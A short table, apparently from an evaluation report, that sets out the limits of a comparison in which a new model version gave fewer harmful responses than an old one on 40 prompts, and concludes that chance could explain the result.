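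| Tuning and variants | No tuning on these prompts; one variant tried and none discarded |
| Null baselines | No repeat run of the old version and no control model trained on neutral data |
| Other explanations | No tests of refusals on harmless requests, general capability or recognition of the test |
| Preregistration | None |
| Claim | The new version gave fewer harmful responses than the old one on these 40 prompts. This is a promising result, but chance could explain it, and the test does not establish that the new version is safer. |
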